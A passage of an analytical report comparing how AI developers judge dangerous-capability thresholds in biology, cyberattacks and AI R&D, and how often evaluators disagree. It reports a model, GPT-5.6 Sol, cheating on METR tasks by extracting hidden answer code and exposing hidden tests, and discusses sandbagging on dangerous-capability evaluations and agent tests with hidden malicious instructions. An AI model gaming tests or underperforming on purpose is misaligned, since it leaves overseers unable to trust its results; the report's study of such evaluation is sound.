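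Anthropic based its decision on a broad set of tests. In *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, counted more than ten biology and chemistry evaluations of Opus 4. They included long virology tasks, attempts to evade the screening of DNA orders, red-teaming (in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model), and a trial of how much the model helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. The institute rated Anthropic's reporting on these tests as highly detailed and Google DeepMind's reporting on Gemini 2.5 Pro as moderately detailed. It found no such tests for DeepSeek's R1.

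In August, Google DeepMind was just as unsure about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a model that explores several lines of reasoning at once. The company reported in the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) that the model's knowledge was sufficient in some scenarios to reach the alert threshold. The company needed more evaluation to decide whether the model had reached the critical level, and it added safeguards in the meantime. All three companies therefore took precautions because they couldn't rule out that a model had reached a threshold.

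By November, Google DeepMind had reached a different conclusion. It reported in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) that further analysis had cleared Deep Think, and that the newer Gemini 3 Pro did not even reach the alert threshold. Yet Gemini 3 Pro scores 3.4 points higher than GPT-5 on the general index and 10.3 points higher than Opus 4. In biology, it did significantly better than Deep Think on LAB-Bench, a set of questions about laboratory work, and about as well on the Virology Capabilities Test.

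Google DeepMind rewrote the threshold between the two decisions. The August version covered a model that substantially increased a low-resourced actor's ability to cause mass casualties by giving significant help with scientific protocols. The September version requires additional expected harm at severe scale. Experts compared Gemini 3 Pro's help with what an attacker could find on the web and found that most of the benefit was time saved. The company judged this benefit too small to add severe harm. Under the older wording, an evaluator could more easily have counted saved time as significant help.

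Google DeepMind defends the new wording as better calibrated to real-world harm. It also had more evidence by then, including outside tests in which Gemini 3 Pro saved time for technically trained users but gave less trained users minimal help and sometimes hindered them. The company also considered early results from a laboratory trial by Panoplia Laboratories, in which novices worked on a biological task with language models or with the internet alone. That trial used Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the company called its results a useful signal but gave no figures.

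However, Google DeepMind concedes that its estimates of harm from biological and similar attacks are highly uncertain. A company that has to estimate both a model's ability and the resulting harm has more room to reach the answer it prefers. The new wording may still be better, but outsiders would find it harder to check.

The change of rule is the best explanation for why Google DeepMind's alert threshold applied to Deep Think but not to Gemini 3 Pro. It probably also explains much of the difference from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose thresholds were closer to the version that Google DeepMind gave up. Judgement may account for some of the rest. Google DeepMind's policy, like its rivals' practice, is to add safeguards when it can't rule out that a model has reached the threshold. The companies therefore formally accept the same burden of proof, but they differed on how much evidence would meet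 it. Differences in measurement could also have contributed, because the companies ran different trials and nobody has published results for all these models from one laboratory trial.

The disagreement affected users less than the labels suggest, because Google DeepMind kept its biology safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution. All three companies therefore protected their models against the same misuse. The label still matters, since a company can withdraw voluntary precautions more easily than safeguards its framework requires.

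In August 2026 the alert threshold applied again. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), some experts who tested the model obtained accurate, usable information for every stage of both attack scenarios they tried. The company nevertheless ruled out the critical level "with reasonable confidence", because the average results were modest and the experts had to steer the model to get certain details. This decision depends on a judgement about whose results count. The average is informative if the threshold is about a typical attacker, but the successful experts' results are better evidence if it is about any attacker with few resources, since an expert can also be short of money.

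Gemini 3.7 Flash would be a good basis for a new comparison in biology. On LABBench2, a test of biological research tasks, Google DeepMind reports 82.1% for its own model, 81.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and 80.1% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. The three are also within two points of each other on Artificial Analysis's general index, so they match both overall and in biology, unlike the pairs from 2025. An auditor would need to check the LABBench2 scores, since Google DeepMind published them, and then look up what OpenAI and Anthropic decided about their own models.

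### Cyberattacks in February 2026

In February, Google DeepMind released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which it described as its most advanced model for complex tasks, two weeks after Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex came out. All three models scored within 0.8 points of each other on the general index, but their developers reached different decisions about them. OpenAI treated its model as High as a precaution, and Anthropic had no threshold to apply. Google DeepMind decided that its model had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level, according to the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* in ConductAtlas, an archive of company documents.

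GPT-5.3 Codex did better than Opus 4.6 at command-line work, which could have justified a stricter decision about it. But Anterola and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 did better on the 32-step cyber range, completing 16 steps on average with 100 million tokens per attempt, while GPT-5.3 Codex completed about 11. Neither finished the attack in ten attempts. GPT-5.3 Codex was the only one of the two that its developer treated as over a cyber threshold, even though it did worse on the test most like a real attack.

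OpenAI could still have been right to treat GPT-5.3 Codex as High. A model can reach High by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws, without completing a whole attack, and the range results give little information about that ability. The contrast with Anthropic comes almost entirely from the two companies' rules. Anthropic had no cyber threshold, so it could not have declared one crossed even if Opus 4.6 had completed all 32 steps in every attempt.

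Google DeepMind did have a threshold. To interpret its tests, the company studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years, divided each into phases and asked experts what each phase had cost. It then estimated how much of that cost AI could remove. The tests measure skills that would lower the cost, such as finding information about a target, building tools and staying hidden.

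Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges on the first version of this test, up from six for earlier models. The model solved two of the 11 through unintended shortcuts, but the company counted them as successes to be cautious. This score put the model over the alert threshold. The company then tested it on a second, harder set of 13 challenges, each simulating an attack from beginning to end. Gemini 3 Pro completed none, and Google DeepMind concluded that it was below the critical level.

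The threshold concerns high-impact attacks, and the harder test measures these more closely than the old one, which covered separate skills. That is a good reason to introduce it, even though doing so just as a model nearly exhausts the old test can look like changing the standard midway. An auditor would want to know whether Google DeepMind had fixed a cut-off for the new test before it saw the score of zero, and how many attempts produced that score. The company makes between 10 and 200 attempts at a challenge and counts it as solved if one succeeds. A model that succeeds in 1% of attempts would have an 87% chance of solving a challenge in 200 attempts but only a 10% chance in ten.

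Google DeepMind and OpenAI responded differently to similar evidence about Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.3 Codex. The models are 2.4 index points and eleven weeks apart, which is slightly too far for a strict audit. Both failed every full attack in their respective tests. Google DeepMind took this as confirmation that its model was below its threshold, while OpenAI treated its model as above its own. Part of the difference comes from how the thresholds are worded, because a model can reach OpenAI's High threshold without completing a full attack. The rest comes from the companies' judgement about how much a failed attack proves. An auditor can't measure how much each factor contributed without a common test of both models.

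Google DeepMind's alert threshold has also become less informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached it in 2025, and so did Deep Think, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Because all of these models reached it, an outsider can't tell from the alert whether the latest is close to the critical level.

### GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each had a model that could complete the 32-step cyber range. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High, while Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold for Claude Mythos Preview. Anterola and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 completed the range in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six, which makes Anthropic's model look far more capable.

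The April decision should be judged on three completions, not the six in the table. In a note to the table, Anterola and colleagues explain that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had reported three completions in ten attempts in April, and that the six come from a later evaluation. They don't explain the rise. The institute may have tested a newer version of Mythos Preview or used different settings, or the rise may be due to chance. The evidence in April was three completions for Mythos Preview against two for the other model. Both models also averaged 22 steps, so their results on the range differed little.

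Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview more tightly than OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.5, even though OpenAI's framework had a cyber threshold and Anthropic's had no rule requiring such safeguards. Anthropic didn't offer Mythos Preview to the general public, and gave access to selected organisations that would use it to find and fix flaws in important software. OpenAI made GPT-5.5 available to customers through its online interface, with the safeguards it applies at its High threshold.

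Other evidence gave Anthropic reason for caution. One outside analysis that Anterola and colleagues cite put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in developing exploits, though its advantage in finding flaws on a fixed budget was less clear. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% on CyberGym, a test built from real software flaws, but the company used a subset of the tasks and its own tools. The best published result on the full set of 1,507 tasks is about 20%. The test conditions differed too much for these two percentages to show which company's model was better at exploiting flaws.

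The companies labelled their models differently because only one of them had a threshold. Their decisions on access differed because they depended on each company's judgement of how dangerous its model was and which safeguards would be enough. The April figures explain little of the contrast. The later figures would seem to explain a great deal, because six completions against two would look like a reason for Anthropic to be stricter.

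In February, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3 Codex as High, although the model averaged about 11 steps on the range and never completed it. This doesn't fit Anterola and colleagues' suggestion that OpenAI and AISI independently recognised a meaningful threshold when models first completed the range. Completing the range may be a sensible minimum for a shared rule, but OpenAI applied a lower threshold for High, at least as a precaution.

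Anthropic's restraint also has a weakness as a safety measure. Because it acted without a written trigger, the company can be stricter than its rivals one month and relax the next without breaking a commitment, and outsiders can't tell in advance what result would lead it to restrict another model. But a written threshold wouldn't necessarily have produced a better outcome in April. OpenAI's threshold required safeguards but still allowed broad access.

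By autumn, the companies' actions had become more alike. OpenAI placed Astra at Critical in September. Google DeepMind has no second cyber threshold, so it could not have given Gemini 4 Argon an equivalent rating. According to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026), it first gave Argon to trusted cyber defenders and planned to offer it to developers and consumers after strengthening safeguards against cyberattacks and biological and other weapons. Google says the model can find, confirm and repair critical software flaws without human help.

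Google DeepMind may also have changed how it applies its thresholds, starting with Argon. Its framework allows the result "cannot rule out being at the CCL", which requires the company to respond as if the model had reached the critical level. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews developers' system cards, wrote in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the company's summary "cannot rule out various thresholds". If cyberattacks are among them, Google DeepMind has adopted the position OpenAI took on GPT-5.3 Codex eight months earlier. Mowshowitz also found the full safety report frustrating because it often gave scores without a way to tell what they meant.

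### AI research and development

Google DeepMind has explained its method for AI R&D in the most detail. The method has two critical levels. A model reaches the automation level if it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. It reaches the acceleration level if the company has used it to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than in the past.

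Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks that take people several hours each. It left out two tasks that required internet access. The model had 16 two-hour attempts at each of the others, and the company usually counted its best result. Scores were scaled so that 1 equals a solution written by a human. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than its predecessors, about twice as high on two of the tasks, but its overall result was substantially below the alert threshold.

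The company's August report gave Deep Think an average score of 0.96, close to the human solution. If the company used the same scale and tasks in November, Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than Deep Think and still fell far short of the alert threshold, which must then be well above the human solution. That could be reasonable, since short research tasks are much easier than doing a team's whole job, but it would mean that a model "substantially below" the threshold wasn't necessarily poor at research.

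Google DeepMind used the same test for the acceleration level. It reasoned that a model below the warning sign for automation couldn't yet speed up progress substantially. This is plausible for a model that can do very little research, but less so for one that works well with people. A model that handled half of every researcher's work could double the company's speed without being able to replace a single team. The acceleration level also refers to what has already happened, so a test before release can't show whether a model that nobody has used yet has reached it.

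By 2026 the company was relying on a wider assessment, which found that Gemini 3.7 Flash could complete individual coding tasks but couldn't turn them into a full research project without people. The contents of the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) list two findings for the stronger model: no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D, and some components becoming automated while people remained involved. This evidence fits the wording of the acceleration level better than a benchmark does, but outsiders can recalculate less of it.

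Anthropic and OpenAI both set a numerical threshold for the pace of progress, but Google DeepMind does not. If half-automated research doubled a developer's pace of progress for a year, the developer would be at Anthropic's threshold but far below OpenAI's, which is a factor of five. It would also be below Google DeepMind's automation level, and whether it had reached Google DeepMind's acceleration level would depend on what "substantially" means.

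Differences between the three companies' rules would therefore explain most of their disagreements about AI R&D, even if their measurements were perfect. Anthropic's rule also requires judgement, because the company has to decide how much of its faster progress up to Mythos Preview came from automated research.

### How Anthropic's biology tests and wording changed

Anthropic's decisions about biology allow a comparison between models from the same developer. After Claude Opus 4, the company mainly assessed models against the upper threshold, which concerns help to capable groups. One indicator was the attack-planning trial. Anterola and colleagues report that the factor rose from 1.82 for Opus 4 to 1.97 for Opus 4.5, just under the warning level of 2.

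Anthropic released the two models six months apart. If the factor had kept rising at the same rate, it would have reached 2 about five weeks after the release of Opus 4.5, and 2.03 by the release of Opus 4.6 in February. Two imprecise results don't establish a trend, but a model only slightly better than Opus 4.5 could have triggered the warning, so the company's next decisions deserved attention.

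The factor is also an awkward measure near this point because it depends on how well people do without the model. If evaluators mark the plans out of 100 and the unaided group averages 55, even perfect plans would give a factor of only 1.82, so no model could reach the warning sign. If the unaided group averaged 25, a model could reach it by raising the average to 50. To interpret the change from 1.82 to 1.97, an auditor would need both groups' scores and would have to know whether Anthropic used the same unaided group in both trials.

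In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz agreed that Anthropic was right to release Opus 4.6 under ASL-3, the same level of safeguards as Opus 4. But he thought the company's process was "breaking down" and was not on course to give reliable answers about Opus 5. He worried, among other things, that a model could deliberately do badly on dangerous-capability tests, since Anthropic had limited means of noticing.

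Anthropic checked for deliberate underperformance in a sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability evaluations, including some from partly trained versions of the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded them for signs of refusal or deliberate inaccuracy, and researchers read those it flagged. They found no explicit case, though the company acknowledged that the check could easily miss subtle underperformance. Mowshowitz suggested comparing a model's results on dangerous biology with its results on related harmless tasks, since excellent results on ordinary virology but oddly weak ones on the dangerous parts would be suspicious.

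In April 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy's named biology tests with an overall argument. It judged Opus 4.7 to be below the upper threshold, although the threshold's literal text suggested otherwise. By August, Anthropic had updated that threshold.

In Anthropic's defence, a threshold that already covers many models can't identify the one that brings a new danger, and keeping it would have forced the company to add safeguards where it saw little extra risk. Google DeepMind gave a similar reason for its revision. But both companies changed their rules when their models were near or possibly over the existing threshold, and both changes made it easier to conclude that a model was below it. A company might do this because it had learned that its threshold was badly worded, or because it wanted to avoid crossing it.

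Anthropic assessed Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 under the same rule and with the same type of trial, so the small difference between them comes from measurement. It decided the case of Opus 4.7 by judgement, because it had set aside the rule's literal text before replacing it. Comparisons with models released after August also involve a new rule. Anthropic could help outsiders separate these causes by repeating the 2025 trial on a current model and publishing both groups' scores, which would show whether the old warning sign would have applied.

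## What happens when several evaluators test the same model

An auditor who compares different developers' models can never be sure that the models are equally capable. But when several evaluators test the same model, any difference in their results must come from chance or from how they ran the test, graded the answers or interpreted the score.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so an evaluator can run the same test twice and get different scores. An auditor who ignores this variation may conclude that two evaluators disagree even though their methods are identical.

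### Repeat runs and differences between evaluators

Suppose several evaluators each test the same model $n$ times. The score that evaluator $j$ gets in run $k$ is

$$y_{jk} = \mu + b_j + \varepsilon_{jk} .$$

Here $\mu$ is the average score across all evaluators, $b_j$ is how far evaluator $j$ typically scores above or below that average, and $\varepsilon_{jk}$ is the random deviation of a single run. If $b_j$ has variance $\sigma_b^2$ and $\varepsilon_{jk}$ has variance $\sigma_w^2$, the shares of the total variation are

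$$\text{between evaluators} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2}, \qquad \text{repeat runs} = \frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2} .$$

The table shows invented scores from three evaluators.

| Evaluator | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean | Variance of its runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 58 | 60 | 62 | 60 | 4 |
| B | 64 | 66 | 68 | 66 | 4 |
| C | 52 | 54 | 56 | 54 | 4 |

The average variance within an evaluator, 4, estimates $\sigma_w^2$. The three means have a variance of 36. Some of that is chance, because each mean comes from only three runs. The auditor therefore subtracts $\sigma_w^2/n$ and gets $\sigma_b^2 \approx 36 - 4/3 \approx 34.7$. Differences between evaluators make up $34.7/38.7$, or about 90%, of the variation.

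If the threshold's cut-off were 60, A would report a crossing after two of its three runs, B after every run, and C after none. More runs would give a more precise mean for each evaluator but wouldn't close the 12-point gap between B and C. If each evaluator had run the test only once, the auditor couldn't have separated variation between evaluators from variation between runs.

### How small choices of method change a score

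The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), a group of government testing bodies, ran its first joint exercise in October and November 2024. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, each institute gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore measured accuracy of 89.9%, the UK 94.8% and the US 96.4%.

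The institutes shared their code and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap to how their programs extracted the final answer from the text and how many tokens they allowed for reasoning. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%, which reduced the variance between the three scores from 11.5 to 0.8. With a cut-off of 92%, Singapore's original score would have led it to a different conclusion from the other two institutes, even though the model was equally good at maths in all three tests.

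On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the institutes deliberately prompted the model in different ways. The US institute had it reason step by step, tuned the instructions to the test, and got a score of 82.7 ± 0.3. With basic instructions, Singapore got 77.5 and the UK got 73.3 ± 0.4. If the margins are standard errors and Singapore's was similar, chance accounts for less than 1% of the variance between the three results. Because the prompts differed by design, the results show how much elicitation can change a score, but not how much the institutes would differ in their normal work. The US result is the most informative for a capability threshold, because the model could evidently do at least that well and an average of the three would understate its ability.

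Agreeing on settings in advance removes some of these differences but can favour one model over another. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes the network's third exercise, which tested agents (models that plan and use tools to complete a task). In its cybersecurity part, the UK, Australia and the European Union's AI Office ran two anonymised open models on two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and Intercode. They began with the same settings, including ten attempts at each task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and then varied them. One model became less accurate as the temperature rose, while the other hardly changed. Using the same temperature would make the institutes' results comparable but could put the first model at a disadvantage. The participants therefore recommend trying several settings on a few tasks before the full test.

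Doubling the token limit to 5 million produced almost no additional successes, although a higher limit helps considerably on the 32-step cyber range. An evaluator can't assume that a limit that was more than enough for one test or model will be enough for another.

The test environment can also lower scores. The two models ran into software faults on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. They could still have solved these tasks in other ways, and UK AISI thinks more capable models probably would have. But a faulty environment tends to make every model look less capable than it is, as weak elicitation does.

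### GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview on the cyber range

Two evaluators can test different versions of a model under the same name. Claude Mythos Preview's completions of the 32-step range rose from three to six, probably because the version changed. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute had received a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the model. This checkpoint also completed a second range in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before, so the improvement was probably not just luck. If one evaluator had reported the three completions and another the six, an auditor who didn't know about the checkpoints would have blamed the evaluators' methods for the difference.

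GPT-5.5's results on the 32-step range differ too. Anterola and colleagues report two completions in ten attempts, and UK AISI reports three. Chance alone is enough to explain this difference. If the model's true success rate were 25%, two evaluators using identical methods would report different counts about 79% of the time. Ten attempts each are enough to detect only very large differences. If one evaluator saw two completions, the other would have to see at least eight for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level under Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts.

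OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published on 23 April, lists a cyber range among the company's tests of the model. A developer's completion rate is comparable with UK AISI's only if both used the same range, checkpoint, tools and token budget. The range matters a great deal. UK AISI's ranges simulate small, undefended networks, and the model starts with access to them. A model could do well there but fail on a range where it had to break in first, so two evaluators could report different results and both be correct.

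### How often published scores diverge

The public record is much larger than these exercises, though less controlled. Reuel and colleagues count two organisations' scores as divergent when they differ by more than 5% of the metric's range, or five percentage points on a test scored from 0% to 100%. They report divergence in 94 of 181 groups (52%) but in only 7.2% of cases, because the two percentages have different denominators.

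The 7.2% refers to pairs of a model and a benchmark for which more than one party published a result. At least one metric diverges in about 65 of the roughly 900 pairs. The 52% refers to metric groups, which are sets of scores from several organisations for the same model, benchmark and metric. Each group belongs to one pair, so the 181 groups cover at most 181 pairs. In the other 700 or more, the parties apparently published no directly comparable scores, and these pairs count as not diverging. The 52% is therefore the more relevant figure for an auditor who wants to know how often evaluators agree when they measure the same thing.

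That figure is high, but it doesn't mean that half of all scores are unreliable, because the 5% limit doesn't account for chance. On a benchmark with 30 questions, two runs that differ by two correct answers are 6.7 points apart. The groups also aren't a random sample of all scores, since organisations choose which models and benchmarks to test.

Errors in matching model names can also create false disagreements. Reuel and colleagues found that "Llama 3.2" scored 20.9% on the benchmark MMLU-Pro according to Hugging Face and 61.8% according to the evaluation group Arcadia Impact. Meta released models of several sizes under that name, so the two organisations may have tested different ones. GPT-5's scores on MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, range from 84.7% to 98.9% across three organisations. This name is less ambiguous, so different settings are a more likely explanation. An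 auditor would need the settings to confirm this, but they are usually missing from the record.

### Measuring agreement on yes-or-no decisions

An auditor needs a measure of agreement for decisions as well as for scores, because a decision is a category rather than a number. The simplest measure is the percentage of cases in which two evaluators make the same decision. But if models rarely cross the threshold, two evaluators who almost always answer "not crossed" will agree most of the time, even if they pick different models as the exceptions.

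Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement $P_o$ with the agreement $P_e$ expected by chance, given how often each evaluator uses each answer:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In the table, evaluators A and B judge 20 models in each of two invented audits.

| Models audited | Both "crossed" | Only A "crossed" | Only B "crossed" | Both "not crossed" | $P_o$ | $P_e$ | $\kappa$ |
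|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly weak | 1 | 1 | 2 | 16 | 85% | 78% | 0.32 |
| Weak and strong | 8 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 85% | 50% | 0.70 |

In the first audit, A declares a crossing for 10% of the models and B for 15%, so the agreement expected by chance is $0.10 \times 0.15 + 0.90 \times 0.85 = 0.78$. The observed 85% is only slightly higher than that. In the second audit, the same 85% is much further above chance.

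For comparison, Reuel and colleagues used kappa to check how consistently two reviewers had classified 730 recommendations from papers on evaluation. On questions with one answer per item, kappa ranged from 0.865 to 0.895, which is very close agreement.

Kappa depends on the mix of cases, so an auditor shouldn't compare values from audits with very different proportions of crossings. Kappa also doesn't show which evaluator is stricter, so the auditor should publish the four counts alongside it. If all five disagreements are crossings that only evaluator A declared, for example, that suggests a difference in thresholds rather than random disagreement. The same formula works with "not ruled out" as a third answer.

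### Automated judges and human annotators

Two exercises by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes tested how much graders disagree. The network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes the second, which Singapore, Japan and the UK led. Singapore ran two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, on prompts in ten languages about privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards. A language model graded the responses, and institutes with expertise in each language then reviewed the same responses, so any disagreement with the automated grades was about grading alone.

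The automated results looked fairly similar across languages, but the reviewers found errors in several of them, especially in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. Even within a single language, the reviewers found room for interpretation despite detailed guides, and they asked for more specific grading criteria. In the cybersecurity part of the exercise, the UK ran Mistral Large on Cybench and a French benchmark. This time the institutes agreed on the prompts beforehand, and they spent less time reconciling results than in 2024.

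The third exercise measured the disagreement. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports how two models behaved as agents in tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information. Some tasks were openly malicious, while others were harmless but contained a hidden malicious instruction or a risk the agent had to notice. The models had 156 tasks in each of nine languages and used simulated tools. Singapore again ran the tests. Two other language models judged whether the agents had acted safely, and human annotators from the participating institutes judged the same transcripts.

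One judge's pass-or-fail verdicts differed from the annotators' in about 23% of cases, ranging from 15% to 36% by language. The other judge's differed in about 28%, ranging from 23% to 41%. According to the annotators, the agents passed about 35% of tasks. If the judges had passed a similar share, kappa would be about 0.5 for the first judge and 0.4 for the second, far below the agreement between the two reviewers of evaluation papers.

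The judges were more lenient than the human annotators in most languages, though both judges were stricter in Mandarin Chinese. In some tasks, an agent began carrying out a malicious request and then paused to ask for clarification. The annotators failed it because it had partly complied, but some judges passed it because it hadn't finished. This kind of leniency is worse for an audit than random error, because running more tasks won't average it out.

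The human verdicts are an imperfect standard because annotators sometimes disagreed about the same transcript or about whether a task was malicious at all, for example whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. An auditor would need to know how often two people disagree on the same transcripts to tell how much of the 23% is the judge's error. The results also come from a single run, and Seah and colleagues warn against reading much into small differences, since two percentage points correspond to about three tasks.

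These judges assessed safe behaviour, so their error rates don't carry over directly to tests of dangerous capability. But a developer that uses a language model to grade answers about virology faces the same problem. It can check the grader by having experts independently mark a sample of the answers.

### How METR scored cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol

An evaluator can get very different results from the same test runs if it hasn't settled on a scoring rule. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a human would need to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same tools. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others its trial submissions included code that revealed the hidden tests.

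| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. UK AISI estimates that time horizons on METR's tasks, measured at 80% reliability, double every 4.2 months. At that pace, a 24-fold gap equals about a year and a half of progress.

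Each rule has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure can understate a model's ability, because the model may also have been able to solve the task properly. Counting it as success credits the model with software work it didn't do, although finding a flaw in the test environment is a skill that could matter under a cyber threshold. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats, so two evaluators with the same scoring rule could still get different results.

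METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It nevertheless concluded that the model didn't meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, because other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested that its abilities weren't far beyond those of existing models. This approach is reasonable when the main test gives no robust estimate, but it makes METR's conclusion less independent, since OpenAI supplied those benchmark scores. If a developer and an outside evaluator both rely on the developer's data, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate tests.

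OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions because of the review, which it understood to be about confidential information. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on such information, and METR says the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### Thirty-two banks and the same borrowers

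Developers have also tested each other's models. In an early example, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of their own safety tests on the other's public models in the summer of 2025 and published the results in August. The two companies used different tests, so the exercise couldn't show whether they would measure the same thing differently. The tests mostly concerned behaviour, such as resisting misuse and inventing facts, and neither company judged whether the other's models had crossed a capability threshold.

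Banking regulators have run an exercise closer to what an audit of determinations needs. Banks must hold capital against the risk that borrowers won't repay them, and regulators allow many large banks to estimate that risk with their own models. A bank that estimates less risk needs less capital, much as a developer that judges its model below a threshold needs fewer safeguards. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) examined why banks' estimates differed so much. Up to three quarters of the variation came from differences in what the banks owned. To study the rest, the committee asked 32 banks from 13 jurisdictions to assess the same borrowers.

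The list contained 46 governments, 77 banks and 1,287 companies. The participating banks estimated each borrower's probability of default, and many also estimated the share of the loan they would lose in a default. They answered only for borrowers to which they already had exposure, so that the regulators would see the estimates they really used.

The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but differed on how risky each one was. For many governments, the middle half of the banks' estimates of the loss in a default spanned 25 to 35 percentage points. Assuming each bank started with a capital ratio of 10%, the committee calculated how much the ratio would change if the bank replaced its own risk weights with the median ones. The change would be less than one percentage point for 22 of the 32 banks, but as much as two for some outliers.

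Evaluators can rank cases in the same order and still disagree about which ones exceed a fixed cut-off. Suppose one bank puts three borrowers' probabilities of default at 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.4%, and another puts them at 0.2%, 0.4% and 0.8%. They rank the borrowers identically, but a limit of 0.3% would exclude one borrower at the first bank and two at the second. Developers could likewise agree on which models are most dangerous but disagree about which have crossed a safety threshold.

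The committee suggested that a shortage of data explained some of the disagreement, since these borrowers rarely default. Developers have even less data when they estimate the risk of a catastrophe. The committee also noticed that some banks gave lower probabilities of default to borrowers from their own region, and a developer could likewise give lower risk estimates to its own models. The committee cautioned that an outlier isn't necessarily wrong, and that regulators would have to investigate each case to find out.

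### A shared-file exercise for developers

In an equivalent exercise for AI, several developers would judge the same evidence. A neutral organisation would prepare perhaps 24 files, each with one model's test results for one domain, such as biology. Every file would describe the tests, the elicitation, the number of attempts and the margins of error, but not the model's name, its developer or the determination. Some files would appear twice, in a different order, to show how often a developer contradicts itself.

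Each developer would rank the files by how dangerous the model seemed and then judge every file twice, once against its own framework and once against a threshold that the organiser had written for everyone. The possible answers would be "crossed", "not crossed" and "not ruled out".

Suppose that developers A and B rank ten of the files identically. Under their own frameworks, A declares the six strongest models over the threshold and B the four strongest. They agree on eight of the ten, and

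$$\kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.48}{1 - 0.48} \approx 0.62 .$$

As with the banks, the disagreement is entirely about level. If B also declares six crossings under the common threshold, the companies' frameworks explain the difference. If B still declares only four, it interprets the same wording differently or requires stronger evidence than A does. To investigate further, the organiser could use two versions of a file that differ only in their margin of error. A developer that treats doubt as a reason for caution should be more willing to answer "not ruled out" when the margin is wide.

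Because all the developers would receive the same test results, the exercise couldn't show whether one of them tests its models less thoroughly than the others, which is an important source of inconsistency. To find that out, several evaluators would have to test the same model themselves, as the government institutes did.

Keeping the model anonymous would be difficult because there are few leading models, and specialists could recognise one from its published scores. The organiser could alter the scores slightly or invent some files, but invented evidence might lack the contradictions that make real decisions hard.

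A company might also judge a file more strictly than its own model, because declaring a crossing on paper has no consequences. The Basel exercise reduced this problem by asking for estimates that banks already used. The organiser of an AI exercise could include a disguised file on each developer's own earlier model and compare the answer with what the company decided at release. If a developer declared a crossing in the exercise but not at release, the organiser could ask what had changed.

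The organiser's choice of files would affect the results, because developers would disagree more often than they do in practice if most cases were borderline, and less often if most were easy. The Basel exercise had a similar limitation, since the companies it covered made up less than 10% of the participating banks' corporate exposure on average.

Biology files would raise the same security problem as publishing detailed biology tests. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members of the network agree that evaluators should explain their methods and make their tests repeatable in principle, but have not settled what evaluators should share when openness could help others reproduce a dangerous capability. The organiser could start with cybersecurity, where a file could include completion rates on a cyber range without describing how to carry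 out the attack.

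## How to compare the rates at which developers declare thresholds crossed

An auditor with determinations from two developers can compare how often each one declares a crossing. The table does this for six cyberattack determinations made from November 2025 to September 2026. It counts precautionary determinations as "over".

| Developer | Models | Over the threshold | Not over | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
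| OpenAI | GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.5, Astra | 3 | 0 | 100% |
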